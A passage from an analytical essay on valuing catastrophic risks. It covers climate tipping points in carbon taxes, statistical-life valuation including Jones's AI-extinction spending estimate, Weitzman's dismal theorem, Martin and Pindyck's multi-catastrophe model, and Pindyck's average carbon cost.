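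The simulations cover two kinds of tipping. One raises climate sensitivity from 3 °C to 4, 5 or 6 °C, and the other cuts the rate at which land and oceans remove carbon dioxide from the air by 25, 50 or 75%. Without tipping, the best carbon tax for 2015 is about $10 per ton, and warming peaks at 3.3 °C. With a chance of the largest increase in sensitivity, the tax rises to $13.50 and peak warming falls to 2.8 °C. With a chance of the largest cut in carbon removal, the tax rises to $14 and peak warming falls to 3.0 °C. If the tipping threshold can be no higher than 3 °C, the tax reaches $16.50, because the remaining chance of tipping is spread over fewer degrees. If the upper limit is very high, tipping has little effect on the tax.

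In their breakdown of the tax increase, the largest part comes from today's emissions changing the chance of tipping in later periods, as in the example of the world that stops at 950 billion tons. The marginal hazard effect for the current period is the second largest, and the differential welfare impact is too small to plot.

Tipping in this model is irreversible, but it only makes the world warm faster or for longer. DICE's smooth damage function still determines how much each degree costs, with no sudden collapse, which helps explain why the increase is only about 40%. The result is good evidence that an economist can include a tipping risk in a price per ton, but weaker evidence about how high that price should be.

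### A harsher catastrophe

*Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend off Climate Catastrophes* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 2018) finds a much higher tax. In its model, a catastrophe permanently cuts productivity, the output the world gets from given amounts of capital and energy, by 20%. The yearly chance of catastrophe is 2.5% when the atmosphere holds 826 billion tons of carbon and 6.7% when it holds twice that. Between and beyond those points, the paper tries two versions, one in which the chance rises in a straight line with the added carbon and one in which it rises with the square.

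They split the best tax into a conventional part for gradual damage, a "risk-averting" part for the effect of emissions on the chance of catastrophe, and a "raising-the-stakes" part for the damage that today's carbon would do after a catastrophe. The figures are long-run values in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, assuming the catastrophe has not happened. The parts don't always add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

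| Part of the tax | Tipping ignored | 20% loss, straight-line hazard | 20% loss, squared hazard | 10% loss, squared hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 15.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Risk-averting | 0 | 35.0 | 51.9 | 24.2 |
| Raising-the-stakes | 0 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
| Total | 15.4 | 54.8 | 71.2 | 41.5 |

The risk-averting part is the hazard price. For each future year, the model multiplies the increase in that year's chance of tipping per ton by the welfare loss, then discounts the result. Halving the productivity loss cuts this part by more than half. The conventional part shrinks when tipping is possible because it includes only the gradual damage that comes before the catastrophe.

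When van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw halve the yearly chance of catastrophe at every level of the squared hazard, the tax rises slightly instead of falling, from $71.20 to $73.10. The yearly chance also acts as a discount rate, because a catastrophe that has already happened can no longer be prevented. If the world is likely to tip soon anyway, making it a little less likely to tip in fifty years has little value. Halving the chance halves the effect of a ton on the odds, which lowers the tax, but it also makes a safe future more likely to last, which raises the tax. Here the second effect is slightly stronger.

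The two economists chose the hazard rates behind the $71 figure for illustration, so it is not an estimate of today's tax. By their calculation, the straight-line version gives a 91% chance of catastrophe within fifty years if the world warms by a further 3 °C in that time. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that nearly three-quarters of the tax depends on how steeply the chance of catastrophe rises with carbon, and a conventional damage estimate contains no information about that.

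Estimates with several tipping points are also high. The model in *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016) nearly doubles the current tax. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016) raises the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116, although part of that increase comes from different assumptions about policymakers' attitudes toward risk. It also finds that crossing one threshold can abruptly raise the social cost of carbon because it makes crossing others more likely, so a tax calculated beforehand would be too low afterward. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) accounts for a changing hazard by writing the tax as a formula with a term that rises as the climate gets closer to tipping.

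Including more sources of risk does not always raise the price. The 2025 review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* reports that a tipping risk and long-run uncertainty about economic growth each raise the social cost of carbon above the DICE value. In the benchmark examples, though, the two together raise it no further than one alone.

### Valuing a small chance of death

For risks to life, economists usually measure the loss with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is willingness to pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million and on average save one life, so the VSL is $10 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not how much money they would accept in exchange for certain death.

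*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this method to the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. US agencies use a VSL of about $10 million, so Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income for the average American. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of income a year. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US gave up about 4% of output facing a 0.3% risk of death, though he doubts that the 4% was well chosen.

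The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much a country should spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones assumes that spending can remove only a fraction of the risk, and that each extra dollar removes less than the one before. In his baseline, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's national income would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%.

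With these values, his model's best policy is to spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years. He then runs 10 million simulations, drawing the extinction risk from 0 to 2%, the share of it that can be removed from 0 to 100%, and the share of that removable risk that spending a year's income would remove from 0 to 99%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of income a year. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. These results give no weight to future generations. Including as many future people as are now alive raises the average to 18.4%.

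The ranges are guesses. Jones's result depends on how much risk a billion dollars of safety work removes, but he offers no evidence for that amount. Lowering the removable share of the risk from 50% to 20% cuts the baseline spending from 15.8% to 5.9%.

The calculation also seems to contain an error. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, or $88,000 per person at the $56,000 of yearly consumption he uses. In the model, this spending lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so the supposedly best policy costs more than twice its benefit.

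The cause appears to be that the model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but compares the benefit with only one year's cost. With the full cost included, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Spending a whole year's income would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars, which reduce the risk most, would return only about 62 cents each. By a rough recalculation, some spending is worthwhile in about one in six simulations, whereas Jones reports two in three. These figures come from the March 2025 working paper, but Jones still claims in the abstract of the later published chapter that spending at least 1% of income a year is justified in most scenarios.

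Spending is easier to justify if the risk is higher. At an extinction risk of 5%, the first dollars would return about $3 each. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He is still right that a government can justify large sums without counting future generations, but only if the risk is well above 1% or safety work achieves more per dollar than his baseline assumes. His calculation is for a whole country's spending, so it doesn't show how much any one AI system changes the risk.

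### When the chance is no longer small

At a 50% risk of death, the same VSL implies a payment of $5 million per person, which most people could not make even if they sold everything and pledged all their future earnings. Expected welfare is still linear in the probability, so a 50% risk lowers it fifty times as much as a 1% risk. The conversion into money fails because people value each remaining dollar more once they have given up most of their wealth.

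The size of the difference can be calculated with a utility function that *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) uses for the risk of death. For someone with $2 million, counting savings and the present value of future earnings, a VSL of $10 million and η = 2, utility when alive is 6 − $2 million ÷ wealth if death has a utility of zero. This person's utility is currently 5.

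| Risk of death | Risk × VSL | Most they would pay to remove the risk | Least they would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9,950 | $10,060 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $667,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 50% | $5,000,000 | $1,430,000 | No sum is enough |

For small risks, the values in the last three columns are nearly equal, so regulators can use one VSL for seat belts, drinking water and air pollution. At a 10% risk, the two amounts differ by a factor of almost four.

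A person's wealth limits how much they are willing to pay. Even to escape certain death, this person would pay at most $1.67 million, because having less than a sixth of their present wealth would be no better for them than death. A poorer person's limit is lower, although they too would lose their whole life.

The compensation people would demand has no such limit, because someone else pays it. Each extra dollar adds less to a person's utility than the last, and they can enjoy the money only if they survive. In this example, no amount of money can raise utility above 6, so a person who accepts a 50% chance of death has an expected utility of at most 3, compared with 5 now. They would refuse any offer if the risk were above one in six. With log utility, some sum would always be enough, but it would quickly become absurdly large as the risk rose.

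For a large risk, multiplying the risk by the VSL overstates what people can pay to avoid it and understates what they would have to receive to accept it. The right amount to use depends on whether people have a right not to bear the risk. If they do, whoever imposes it needs their consent, so the analyst should use the amount they would accept. If they have to buy their own protection, the analyst should use the amount they would pay.

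### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The hazard price multiplies a small change in probability by the size of the loss, so it works only if the loss has a definite size. In the same 2009 paper, Weitzman argues that the losses from some catastrophes do not. In the argument for his "dismal theorem," he asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit about two centuries from now.

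1. The extra unit is worth more the poorer people turn out to be. With η = 2, it is worth 100 times as much if consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.
2. The expected value of the unit adds up all the possible futures, each with its own probability.
3. If future growth follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and everyone knows how wide it is, the probability of extreme collapse shrinks so fast that the sum is finite.
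4. Nobody does know how wide it is. People have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and extreme collapses are almost absent from the record.
5. Allowing for that ignorance means averaging over narrow and wide bell curves. The average has a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks much more slowly.
6. In the fat tail, the value of the extra unit grows faster than the probability shrinks. The sum is infinite, however many observations people have.

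A made-up example compares how fast the probability shrinks with how fast the value grows. Suppose there are four possible collapses, each ten times deeper than the one before, with probabilities that fall slowly, as in a fat tail.

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra unit (today = 1) | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 3,200 | 10,000 | 3 |
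| 1/1,000 | 1 in 24,300 | 1,000,000 | 41 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 102,400 | 100,000,000 | 977 |

The least likely collapse contributes almost all of the total, and a fifth row would contribute even more. If the chances instead followed a bell curve centred on today's consumption, with the same 1-in-100 chance in the top row, the chance in the second row would be about 1 in 600,000. That row would add only 0.02, and the rows below it almost nothing.

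Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a floor under consumption, below which people die. He ties the floor to something like a value of a statistical life (VSL) for civilization, so the floor is lower if people would pay more to avoid a small risk of civilization ending. With η = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if this value is 100 times yearly consumption, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. The exact theorem is that the price of the guaranteed unit grows without limit as this value grows.

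To apply the theorem to climate change, he assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases eventually warms the world by more than 10 °C, and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". That uncertainty was central to his argument, because knowing less about the tail of the distribution makes it fatter.

### Bounding the loss

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who created DICE, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) concludes that these conditions "do not apply to a wide range of potential uncertain scenarios", but agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters. Nordhaus (2010) describes them as conditions on both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk; changing either can remove the infinity.

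One way to keep extremely unlikely outcomes from dominating the expected loss is to limit utility, so that no outcome can be worse than some fixed level. Each such outcome can then add only a tiny amount to the expected loss. Extinction is a natural choice for the worst outcome, at least for people who give no weight to future generations and think no future could be worse than death. The other way is to limit the tail, by ruling out collapses beyond a certain depth or by assuming that their probability falls quickly as they get deeper. Physical limits on warming might justify this, but they would not determine how much harm the maximum warming would do.

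Weitzman had anticipated both replies. He agrees that it is easy to replace infinity with a finite number, but objects that the number then depends on where the analyst puts the limit. The four collapses in the table illustrate his objection. If an analyst treats everything below the floor as if it were at the floor, the total is about 5 with a floor of 1/100 and about 55 with a floor of 1/1,000. No experience would help choose between the two floors. More data would eventually make the choice of any fixed floor unimportant, but a critic could always propose a lower one. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

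The infinite price applies only to the first tiny amount of guaranteed consumption. Once a society has guaranteed itself 1% of today's consumption in every possible future, an extra unit can never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth now, so the price is finite. People today also can't give up more than they have. The infinite price is therefore another example of a marginal price that fails when applied to a large change.

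Nordhaus is right that the theorem does not require unlimited spending, but cutting off the tail can, as Weitzman argues, hide the assumption that determines the answer. Weitzman's objection is weak when the loss has an obvious maximum, as with a dam that can destroy only the valley below it. It is much stronger for a catastrophe that could affect the whole world. Economists can still publish a hazard price for such a catastrophe, but they should publish it for several floors so that readers can see how much of the price comes from the evidence and how much from the floor.

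## Valuing several catastrophic risks together

The hazard price depends on V₀ − V₁, the gap between welfare without a catastrophe and welfare with it. Both cases include other dangers, and the gap changes when a government removes one of them. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) analyze how this affects a society facing several threats at once. To their knowledge, every earlier study of climate catastrophe had treated it in isolation. MIT Sloan reports that Pindyck asked at a conference in Chile whether economists could compute a "social cost" of nuclear terrorism, as they do for carbon, and then deal with each threat in turn, and answered that they could not.

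### Why the projects interact

Suppose a government spends e₁ on one project and e₂ on another, and W is the resulting welfare after costs. The second-order Taylor expansion is

W(e₁, e₂) ≈ W(0, 0) + e₁W₁ + e₂W₂ + ½e₁²W₁₁ + ½e₂²W₂₂ + e₁e₂W₁₂

Here W₁ is the welfare effect of the first dollar spent on project 1, and the terms with two subscripts describe how such effects change as spending rises. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis keeps W₁ and W₂ and drops the last three terms. Two of those are the single-project error that Dietz and Hepburn studied. The third, e₁e₂W₁₂, is zero unless both projects go ahead, so an analyst who studies either project alone will miss it.

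The cross term is negligible for two small projects, but a hundred small projects form 4,950 pairs, and their cross terms can add up to a large amount.

### Two catastrophes and two periods

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, consumption is 1 today. Each of two catastrophes is certain to halve consumption at a later date unless the government averts it. With no discounting and η equal to 2, welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later).

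| Catastrophes averted | Later consumption, before costs | Welfare if averting is free | Welfare if each project costs 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | −5 | −5 |
| One | 0.5 | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | 1 | −2 | −4.73 |

Willingness to pay (WTP) here is the largest share of consumption, w, that people would give up in both periods to avert a catastrophe. If they avert one catastrophe and the other remains, welfare is −3 ÷ (1 − w), which equals −5, the level with neither averted, when w is 0.40. If they avert both, welfare is −2 ÷ (1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 0.60. WTP to avert both is therefore 0.60, less than the 0.80 found by adding the two separate values. If the second catastrophe had never existed, WTP to avert the first would be only 0.33.

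Background risk, the danger from threats that remain, accounts for the difference between 0.33 and 0.40. Halving consumption destroys 0.5 units in a society that starts at 1 and only 0.25 in one that starts at 0.5, but the poorer society loses twice as much utility.

If averting each catastrophe costs 0.35, the government should avert exactly one, and it doesn't matter which. Either project looks worthwhile when the analyst assumes that the other threat will remain, but once one threat is gone, averting the other is worth only 0.33.

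Martin and Pindyck attribute the fall partly to the first payment, which leaves people poorer and makes a second payment hurt more. But being poorer also makes the second catastrophe hurt more, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly, so the second project would be worth 0.33 of remaining consumption even if the first had been free. The effects cancel only if the second project costs 35% of what people have left. If it cost 35% of original consumption, averting both catastrophes would leave people with 30% of that original amount, and welfare would be −6.67, worse than doing nothing. Martin and Pindyck treat the second cost as a share of remaining consumption and call this the conservative choice.

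The direction of the background effect depends on η. Repeating the calculation for other values gives these figures:

| η | WTP if it is the only threat | WTP if the other threat remains | WTP to avert both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

With log utility (η = 1), the smaller loss of consumption and the higher value of each unit offset each other, so the analyst can judge each project separately. When η is below 1, background risk lowers the value of averting a catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck assume η is above 1, citing a range of 2 to 5 in finance and macroeconomics.

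### Catastrophes that arrive at random

Their full model replaces the two certain disasters with any number of random ones. Consumption per person grows at rate g. Catastrophes of type i strike λᵢ times a year on average and can recur. Each strike permanently cuts consumption to a random fraction z of its previous level, independently of the other types. Because the odds stay constant and every loss is proportional to consumption, people would pay the same share of consumption in any year to eliminate a given threat.

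In simplified notation, welfare is

welfare = 1 ÷ [(1 − η) × D], where D = δ + (η − 1)g − (h₁ + h₂ + …)

and hᵢ = λᵢ × (average of z^(1−η) − 1) measures how harmful threat i is. When η is above 1, welfare is negative and a larger D is better. Averting a catastrophe removes its h from the sum. Background risk works through D: the more threats remain, the smaller D is, and the more difference it makes to remove a given h.

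To choose among projects, Martin and Pindyck convert each WTP (wᵢ) and each cost (τᵢ, a permanent tax on consumption) into utility terms:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the B's) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)'s)

They summarize the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". In general, the analyst has to try every combination of threats, and seven threats have 128 combinations.

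A large first project can make a second one much less attractive. In one of their cases, with η = 3, people would give up 60% of consumption to avert the first catastrophe alone and 20% to avert the second alone. Averting the second costs 10% of consumption. Once the government has averted the first, averting the second is worth only 4.3%, which is less than it costs, so the second project should not go ahead.

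### Why worst-first can fail

Dealing with the worst threat first and then checking whether the next is worth tackling can lead to the wrong choice of projects. Martin and Pindyck show this with an example in which η = 2. The first project costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. The second and third each cost a fifth and are worth three-eighths.

| Catastrophes averted | Value under the rule |
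|---|---|
| First only | 1.33 |
| Second only | 1.28 |
| First and second | 1.39 |
| Second and third | 1.41 |
| All three | 1.37 |

At η = 2, a value of 1.33 means that the policy is as good as 33% more consumption forever. A government that starts with the worst threat will avert the first catastrophe, then the second, and stop at a value of 1.39. It would do better to avert the second and third instead of the first. Those two projects together cost 36% of consumption, only slightly more than the first project, and they remove more risk.

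Testing projects one at a time can also fail when they are small but numerous. Martin and Pindyck (2014) note in the working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing many identical threats could spend almost all its consumption averting them, even though each project passes a cost-benefit test. If each project is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, a hundred of them would take 78% of consumption. Under their rule, society should undertake 17 of these projects at η = 2 and only 6 at η = 4.

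### Bounds that settle the easy cases

An analyst can often avoid the search. *The Benefit-Cost Ratio as a Decision Criteria When Managing Catastrophes* (2020) notes that when risk aversion is high enough, background risk always pushes the benefit of averting a catastrophe upward, which makes it possible to put limits on WTP and on the best policy. In Martin and Pindyck's model, WTP is lowest when the catastrophe is the only threat and highest when every other threat remains. Comparing the cost with these two values gives a check much like the earlier one with two consumption paths:

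- If the project costs less than the lower value, it should go ahead whatever else the government does.
- If it costs at least as much as the higher value, it should never go ahead.
- If the cost lies between them, the answer depends on the other projects.

The two-period example falls in the middle range, since 0.35 lies between 0.33 and 0.40. All three projects in the worst-first example do too. If each catastrophe were the only threat, averting the first would be worth 31% of consumption and averting each of the others 19%, slightly less than the projects cost.

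### Seven real threats

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven threats, with g and δ both at 2%. Each WTP figure assumes the other six threats remain. The "only threat" columns below come from the same formulas with the others removed. Losses, costs and WTP are percentages of consumption.

| Threat | Strikes per year | Average loss | Cost | WTP, η = 2: only threat | WTP, η = 2: others remain | WTP, η = 4: only threat | WTP, η = 4: others remain |
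|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17 | 2 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 30.9 |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20 | 4 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 14.1 |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

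Each of the seven projects is worth more than it costs if the other threats remain, so a project-by-project test would approve them all. But the best policy at η = 2 leaves out climate and earthquakes. At η = 4, it includes climate but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. The WTP figures for the individual threats add up to 46% of consumption at η = 2 and 91% at η = 4, but people would pay only 34% and 44% to avert all seven.

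The "only threat" columns happen to give the right answer for both values of η. The best policies remove most of the background risk, so each project is worth little more than if its threat were the only one. This doesn't always hold, as the worst-first example shows, but the lower figure is the better guide for a government that plans to tackle most of its large risks.

Averting all seven catastrophes is slightly worse than averting the best set. At η = 2, averting the best set is worth as much as a permanent 28% increase in consumption, and averting all seven is worth as much as a 27% increase, a loss of about 1% of consumption. At η = 4, the loss is about 2%.

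Climate's WTP rises so much at η = 4 partly because D is then close to zero, which magnifies every benefit. D falls from 0.08 with no threats to 0.015 with all seven. A little above η = 4.3, D reaches zero and the expected loss becomes infinite, which reflects the same sensitivity to extreme losses that underlies Weitzman's theorem.

Martin and Pindyck call their inputs "speculative and largely illustrative". They know of no estimate of the cost of preventing a mega-virus, so they use 2% as a best guess. For climate, they double the middle of the range of estimates for complying with the Kyoto Protocol. Their rate for nuclear terrorism averages one source that implies 0.07 attacks a year with others that imply 0.005, and they assume the same rate for bioterrorism. The rows also cover different places. The climate loss is a share of world output, the nuclear deaths are a share of the US population,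 and the flood and storm figures are averages across 196 countries.

Some of these choices determine the result. If nuclear attacks come at the lower rate of 0.005 a year, averting them is worth 1.1% of consumption at η = 2 and 1.6% at η = 4, even with all the other threats in place. A project to avert them at a cost of 3% should then never go ahead. The application shows how the method works, but it gives no sound basis for ranking the seven threats.

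### Counting deaths as well as lost consumption

Jones's estimate for AI risk counts lives but covers only one threat. Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model covers many threats but converts deaths into lost consumption, treating a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people as a 17.5% fall in everyone's consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020) models deaths directly. It covers pandemics, which kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged, and economic contractions, which cut consumption but kill nobody.

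They set the value of a statistical life (VSL) at seven times lifetime consumption. At η = 2, a death then counts the same as losing 88% of one's consumption, and an event that kills 5% of the population counts the same as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption.

In the more cautious case, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people, and an economic contraction averaging 12% comes every 13 years. With η = 3, society would pay about 10% of consumption to end pandemics and 23% to end contractions. Without the risk of contractions, it would pay about a third less to end pandemics. Under more pessimistic assumptions about both threats, it would pay 18% to end pandemics and 31% to end contractions.

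The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a questionable measure for losses on this scale. Martin and Pindyck note that applying it to the whole US population gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of 40 years of US output. They concede that this overstates what society would pay. But even if the VSL is only two or three times lifetime consumption, willingness to pay to end pandemics is 4% to 9% of consumption, far above current spending.

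Including deaths also invalidates the rule that benefits add and costs multiply, so the analyst has to compute welfare separately for each combination of projects.

The background effect now also depends on how the model values death. Martin and Pindyck make the VSL a fixed multiple of consumption. If consumption halves, the VSL in dollars also halves, but at η = 2 each dollar adds four times as much utility, so the utility lost to a death doubles. The utility function in the previous section gives the opposite result because it fixes the utility of death at zero. Halving a person's wealth lowers their utility from 5 to 4, so they have less to lose by dying. With that function, economic risk lowers the WTP to prevent pandemics. Martin and Pindyck reject a fixed utility of death because they think it can greatly understate the loss, but the large interaction they find between the two threats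 depends on rejecting it.

### Pricing one risk among many

Background risk affects even the price of a very small change in one hazard. In the 2015 model, the value of a small cut in λᵢ, as a share of consumption, is proportional to 1 ÷ D, and D includes every remaining threat. With the seven-threat inputs and η = 2, the price of climate risk is 46% higher when the other six threats are present than when climate is the only threat. At η = 4, it is 4.6 times as high. If the government then funds the five projects that are best at η = 2, the price at that η falls by 31%. At η = 4, averting mega-viruses, nuclear terrorism and floods lowers it by 75%.

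So a price calculated for one risk alone is too low if other threats will remain, but including today's other threats makes it too high if other projects will soon remove them. The analyst therefore has to forecast which projects will go ahead, just as pricing a ton of carbon requires forecasting everyone else's emissions. A summary by the American Economic Association illustrates the second error with a society deciding whether to build a defence against asteroids. If the society eliminates the risk of catastrophic climate change in the meantime, it should be more willing to live with the asteroid risk.

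These conclusions hold only if η is above 1 and the threats strike independently at constant rates. Martin and Pindyck admit that the rate for a climate catastrophe is more likely to rise, and that one might happen only once. Tsur and Zemel (2016), in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*, extend the framework to hazards that policy can change and to protection that builds up gradually.

The independence of these threats is also doubtful. Sepasspour (2023) argues in *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* that they share drivers like geopolitical competition and technological advance, so one project may reduce several of them. Martin and Pindyck's framework can treat such a project as a single item with a combined benefit. For example, their separate costs for stopping nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, each 3% of consumption, both include surveillance.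 At η = 4, if sharing surveillance cut the extra cost of stopping bioterrorism below 1.9% of consumption, stopping bioterrorism would join the best set of projects.

The model also assumes that someone always survives to face the next catastrophe. Suppose instead that each of two threats has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone, that each year of survival is equally good, and that future years are discounted at 1% annually. The expected future is then worth about 33 years. Removing one threat raises this to 50, a gain of 17 years, and then removing the other as well raises it to 100, a gain of 50. Removing either threat therefore makes removing the other more valuable, and background risk lowers the price of a hazard instead of raising it.

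## Turning a total loss into a charge

When a government values a catastrophe by comparing whole outcomes, it gets one very large number. But people raise the risk through much smaller decisions, such as whether to burn another ton of coal, so the government still has to work out what to charge them. In the earlier threshold example, a loss of $100 trillion occurs at some unknown point in the next 1,000 billion tons of emissions. The government could divide the loss among the tons, bill each emitter for the harm expected from all its emissions, cap total emissions, or choose a target and derive a price from it.

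### An average price

Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, divides the value of avoiding an extreme outcome by the emission cut needed to avoid it. His calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how likely climate change is to reduce world output by various percentages in fifty years if governments adopt no new policies.
2. Remove the outcomes in which output falls by 20% or more, and calculate the present value of the output this saves on average.
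3. Estimate how much more slowly emissions must grow to rule those outcomes out, and add up the tons cut, discounting future tons at the same rate as future output.
4. Divide the value by the tons.

He illustrates the method with a hypothetical expert who sees a 5% chance of losing 20% of output, a 4% chance of losing half, and otherwise smaller losses or none. The expected loss is about 5% of output, and removing the two worst outcomes lowers it to 2.3%. If the economy grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%, the saving is worth 1.18 years of current output. If emissions must shrink by 2% a year instead of growing by 2%, the discounted cut is about 33 times this year's emissions. Dividing the saving by the cut, using the earlier figures for world output ($70 trillion) and emissions (35.6 billion tons), gives an average of about $70 per ton.

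Discounting tons makes sense because Pindyck assumes that cutting a ton always costs the same in real terms. The total cost of the programme is therefore that cost multiplied by the discounted tons, and the average is the cost per ton at which the whole programme breaks even. In the example, the cuts are worth making if they cost less than $70 a ton.

Pindyck prefers this average to the standard SCC for several reasons. The standard SCC is the right tax today only if present and future emissions follow the best possible path. It also keeps changing, and governments need a guide that lasts because they find it hard to agree on any policy. The average is also less sensitive to the discount rate. In the example, raising the rate from 3% to 6% cuts the value of the saved output by nine-tenths but lowers the average only from $87 to $56, because the higher rate also shrinks the discounted number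 of tons. A marginal price has no such offset because it divides by one ton emitted today. Finally, no expert can say what one ton of carbon dioxide will do, but many have opinions about what it would take to avoid a disaster.

He collected those opinions in 2016. To find experts, he searched for publications on climate change from the previous ten years and kept the most cited tenth in each of five research areas. He emailed 6,833 of their authors, and about 9% gave usable answers. He asked for the chances of various losses of output by 2066, the growth rate of emissions without new policies, the emissions growth rate that would avoid a 20% loss of output, and a discount rate.

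The answers implied an average SCC of $200 per ton or more. Climate scientists' answers implied about $300 or more and economists' about $170. When Pindyck removed outliers and kept only people who were very confident of their probabilities, the average fell to between $80 and $100, at least double the US government's estimate of about $40. Many respondents saw at least a 20% chance of losing 20% or more of output, and these extreme outcomes account for most of the estimated SCC.

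Opinions varied so widely that Pindyck declines to name a single estimate. He also could not interview respondents, so some may have misunderstood the questions. With so few usable replies, the figures could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to answer. They could also be too low, because the method counts a halving of output as a 50% loss, and with η = 2 the loss of utility is twice what that valuation implies.

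The average works less well as a tax. In the threshold example, it is $100 per ton at every point, even when people are sure that the threshold lies in the last 100 billion tons. Suppose 950 billion tons of emissions are worth more than $100 per ton to emitters. With a $100 tax, emissions stop at 950 billion tons, where the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If the last 50 billion of those tons are worth $150 each, emitters gain $7.5 trillion from them and impose an expected loss of $50 trillion.

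Pindyck could reply that his method divides by the cut needed to avoid the loss, not by all the tons. If the world is heading for 1,000 billion tons, that cut is 100 billion tons and the average is $1,000 per ton, which is correct for those tons. But if the world is heading for 1,500 billion, the cut is 600 billion and the average is only $167, and a tax of $167 might not produce a cut that large. The average shows whether the cut is worth its cost, but a government still needs another way to achieve it. In the first version of the paper, Pindyck (2016) called the average "a more useful guide for policy than the marginal SCC". Two years later, he claimed only that it can be a useful guide, which seems about right.

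### A bill for the whole expected harm

A tax can have more than one rate. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, propose a schedule in which the total bill for each quantity equals the total harm expected from it.

Suppose a company stores explosive chemicals near a town, and an accident would do $1 billion of damage. With one tank, the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000. The chance rises with the square of the number of tanks, so it is 25 in 10,000 with five tanks and 100 in 10,000 with ten. Each tank earns the company $1 million.

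| Tanks | Earnings | Bill under the schedule | Left for the company | Bill at $100,000 per tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.9 million | $0.1 million |
| 5 | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | $1 million |

Under the schedule, the company chooses five tanks, which is also the best number for the company and the town together. If the regulator instead measured the harm from one tank and charged $100,000 for each, the company would build as many tanks as it had room for.

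Kaplow and Shavell's proof compares the company with a fully informed ruler who wants the lowest total cost. The ruler would minimise the cost of precautions plus expected harm, while the company minimises the cost of precautions plus its bill. If the bill equals expected harm, both minimise the same sum and choose the same precautions.

This approach avoids much of the criticism of marginal pricing. Dietz and Hepburn object to multiplying the price of a small change by the size of a large one, which the schedule doesn't do. If ten tanks could destroy the regional economy, the analyst would compare the region with and without that disaster and enter the full difference as the loss for ten tanks. It is still difficult to convert a large welfare loss into dollars, and the payer's wealth is still limited, though that limit matters less if the regulator charges for the expected harm in advance.

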